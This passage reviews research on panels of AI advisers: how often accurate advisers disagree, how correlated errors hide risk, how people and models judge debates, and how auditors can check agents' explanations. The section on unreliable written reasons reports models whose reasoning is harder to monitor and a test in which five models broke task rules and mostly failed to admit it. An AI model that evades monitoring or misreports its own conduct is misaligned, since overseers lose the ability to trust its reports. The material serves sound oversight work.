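A vote can split even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often good advisers disagree. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as a panel grows, provided its members are independent and each is right more than half the time. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a larger panel is also more likely to look divided.

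If five advisers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. At least one adviser therefore dissents in about 67% of cases, although the majority is right in about 94%.

The size of the split is more informative than its existence. If p is each adviser's chance of being right, q is 1 − p and d is the winning margin in votes, then:

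chance that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

For the five advisers, this gives:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |

A 3–2 majority is as reliable as one adviser because the other four votes cancel out, so readers are right to trust it less than a 4–1 majority. An auditor should expect to see one dissenter among five most often. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "visible dissent" only for votes with at least two advisers on each side, which occur in 25.6% of these cases. They still recommend showing a minority answer that points to a serious risk.

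#### The crossing point at four fifths

As a panel grows, a right majority and visible dissent both become almost certain. Which of them gets there faster depends on how accurate the advisers are. To compare them, consider how quickly the opposite of each becomes rare in a panel of K advisers:

- Near-unanimity: the chance that all K advisers are right is p^K. Allowing for one dissenter multiplies this by a factor that grows only about as fast as K, which hardly matters in a large panel.
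- A wrong majority: this happens mostly through narrow defeats, with about half the advisers right. Each particular pattern of that kind has probability (pq)^(K/2), and there are roughly 2^K such patterns, so the total shrinks like (2√(pq))^K.

Visible dissent approaches certainty faster when near-unanimity shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority:

p < 2√(pq)

p² < 4pq

p < 4q = 4(1 − p)

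p < 4/5

When advisers are right 70% of the time, visible dissent becomes at least as likely as a correct majority once a panel has 14 members. At 60%, this takes six members, and at 80% or more, it never happens. Sasahara and colleagues suggest testing ways of presenting disagreement around these panel sizes. The sizes are of little use to an auditor, because they come from comparing how often dissent and correct majorities occur across many questions. An auditor deciding whether to trust a particular verdict can use the margin instead.

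#### Reading splits when errors are correlated

All these figures assume independence, which agents built from similar models do not have. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time:

| Correlation in the simulation | Visible dissent | All 14 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 1 in 66 |

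Correlated errors make the panel look more united and make its unanimity much less trustworthy. Suppose the five advisers from the earlier table all repeat one shared answer on 30% of questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. They answer the remaining questions independently. They then disagree on 47% of questions instead of 67%. A unanimous verdict is right 89% of the time, but a 4–1 verdict is still right 98.5% of the time, because a dissent means the advisers were not all repeating the same answer.

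An auditor can therefore compare the observed rate of splits with the rate expected if the agents erred independently. Fewer splits than expected suggest that the agents share errors, but the comparison can easily mislead if the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose 14 independent advisers answer a mixture of questions, and each adviser has a 51% chance of being right on some and an 89% chance on the others. Visible dissent then occurs in 73% of cases, compared with 95% if every question had the average difficulty. The auditor should compare questions of similar difficulty, or measure the correlation between errors directly on a test set. Sasahara and colleagues cite one such audit, in which nine leading models serving as judges provided only about two independent votes.

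The calculation applies to blind answers, not to votes taken after a discussion.

### Who should read the record

Experiments on judged debate offer some evidence on whether people or models are better readers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an extended version of a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology. One pair of statements concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each side wrote three short contributions, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the contributions.

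The study involved 507 people in all, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. A second group of people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The models in this table judged debates without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
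| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models shown, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Debate therefore helped people but gave AI judges no general benefit. Most of the models were still far more accurate than the people, both before and after debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. The human result is modest, given that guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be chance.

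Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Other studies found larger benefits for AI judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate improved on a single adviser in code, logic and mathematics once the judge was capable enough. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. A designer can't assume that a given model will read a record well, and should first test it on records whose right answers are known.

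Using several readers helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss their verdicts did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

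Panels of AI judges that discussed their verdicts did better when the judges had different models and personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the right one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

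These results are a reason to give the record to several different readers, who reach their verdicts separately before anyone combines them. The results come from debates in which each side had to defend an assigned answer, so they apply only partly to a loop whose agents are free to concede. The judges also saw only the arguments. An auditor who can open the cited sources or rerun a calculation should do better than one who has to decide which side sounds right.

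### When the written reasons are unreliable

A complete transcript can still leave out what determined an answer. Agents often settle on an answer before explaining it, and some models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites recent evidence that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to how leading models make decisions. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and the reasoning it does write is substantially harder to monitor. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

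Asking a model what it did is not a reliable substitute for a record. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each. All five broke the rules of a task in some runs. When asked about it, they named the violation and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning for the step in question. Breaking rules in a security test is different from changing an answer in a discussion, but in both cases the explanation comes from the system the auditor is examining.

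Events recorded by software are better evidence than an agent's explanations. A log can show the agent's blind answer, the messages in its prompt, the files it opened and the output of any program it ran. An auditor can also test an explanation by replaying a turn. Suppose an agent switched its answer and credited a peer's objection. The auditor runs the turn ten times with the objection and ten times without it. If the agent switches nine times with the objection and twice without it, the objection had a large effect. If it switches about as often either way, the explanation is probably wrong. Replays require the original model and the exact prompt, so the log has to identify both. Even if replays show that the objection changed the agent's answer, the auditor still has to check whether the objection was correct.

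### Whether disagreement reports improve decisions

None of these studies shows that a structured report of unresolved disputes improves the later decisions of someone who has to act on the loop's answer. AgentAuditor and Minority Sentinel show that a program can sometimes use a record to pick a better answer, and Carro and colleagues' experiments show that people can learn from opposing arguments. Sasahara and colleagues leave the best way to present disagreement for experiments to determine.

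*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes closer, because it showed people the predictions of several AI advisers on tasks involving income, reoffending and dating. With three advisers, people's accuracy improved in most cases whether or not the advisers agreed. With five, a nearly even split created uncertainty and made decisions worse. Seeing that advisers disagree, without seeing why, can therefore harm a decision, at least when the panel is almost evenly divided. A report that explains the dispute might prevent this, or it might confuse readers further.

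A trial could settle the matter by giving people cases in which the researchers know whether the loop's answer is right. One group would see only the answer, another would also see the blind and final votes, and a third would receive the full disagreement report. The researchers should score the cases with right and wrong answers separately, because a report that made people doubt everything would help when the answer was wrong and do harm when it was right. They should also record how long people take. A follow-up could then change one of the facts behind a decision, such as the battery warranty in the bus example, and check which group notices that the decision should be reconsidered.
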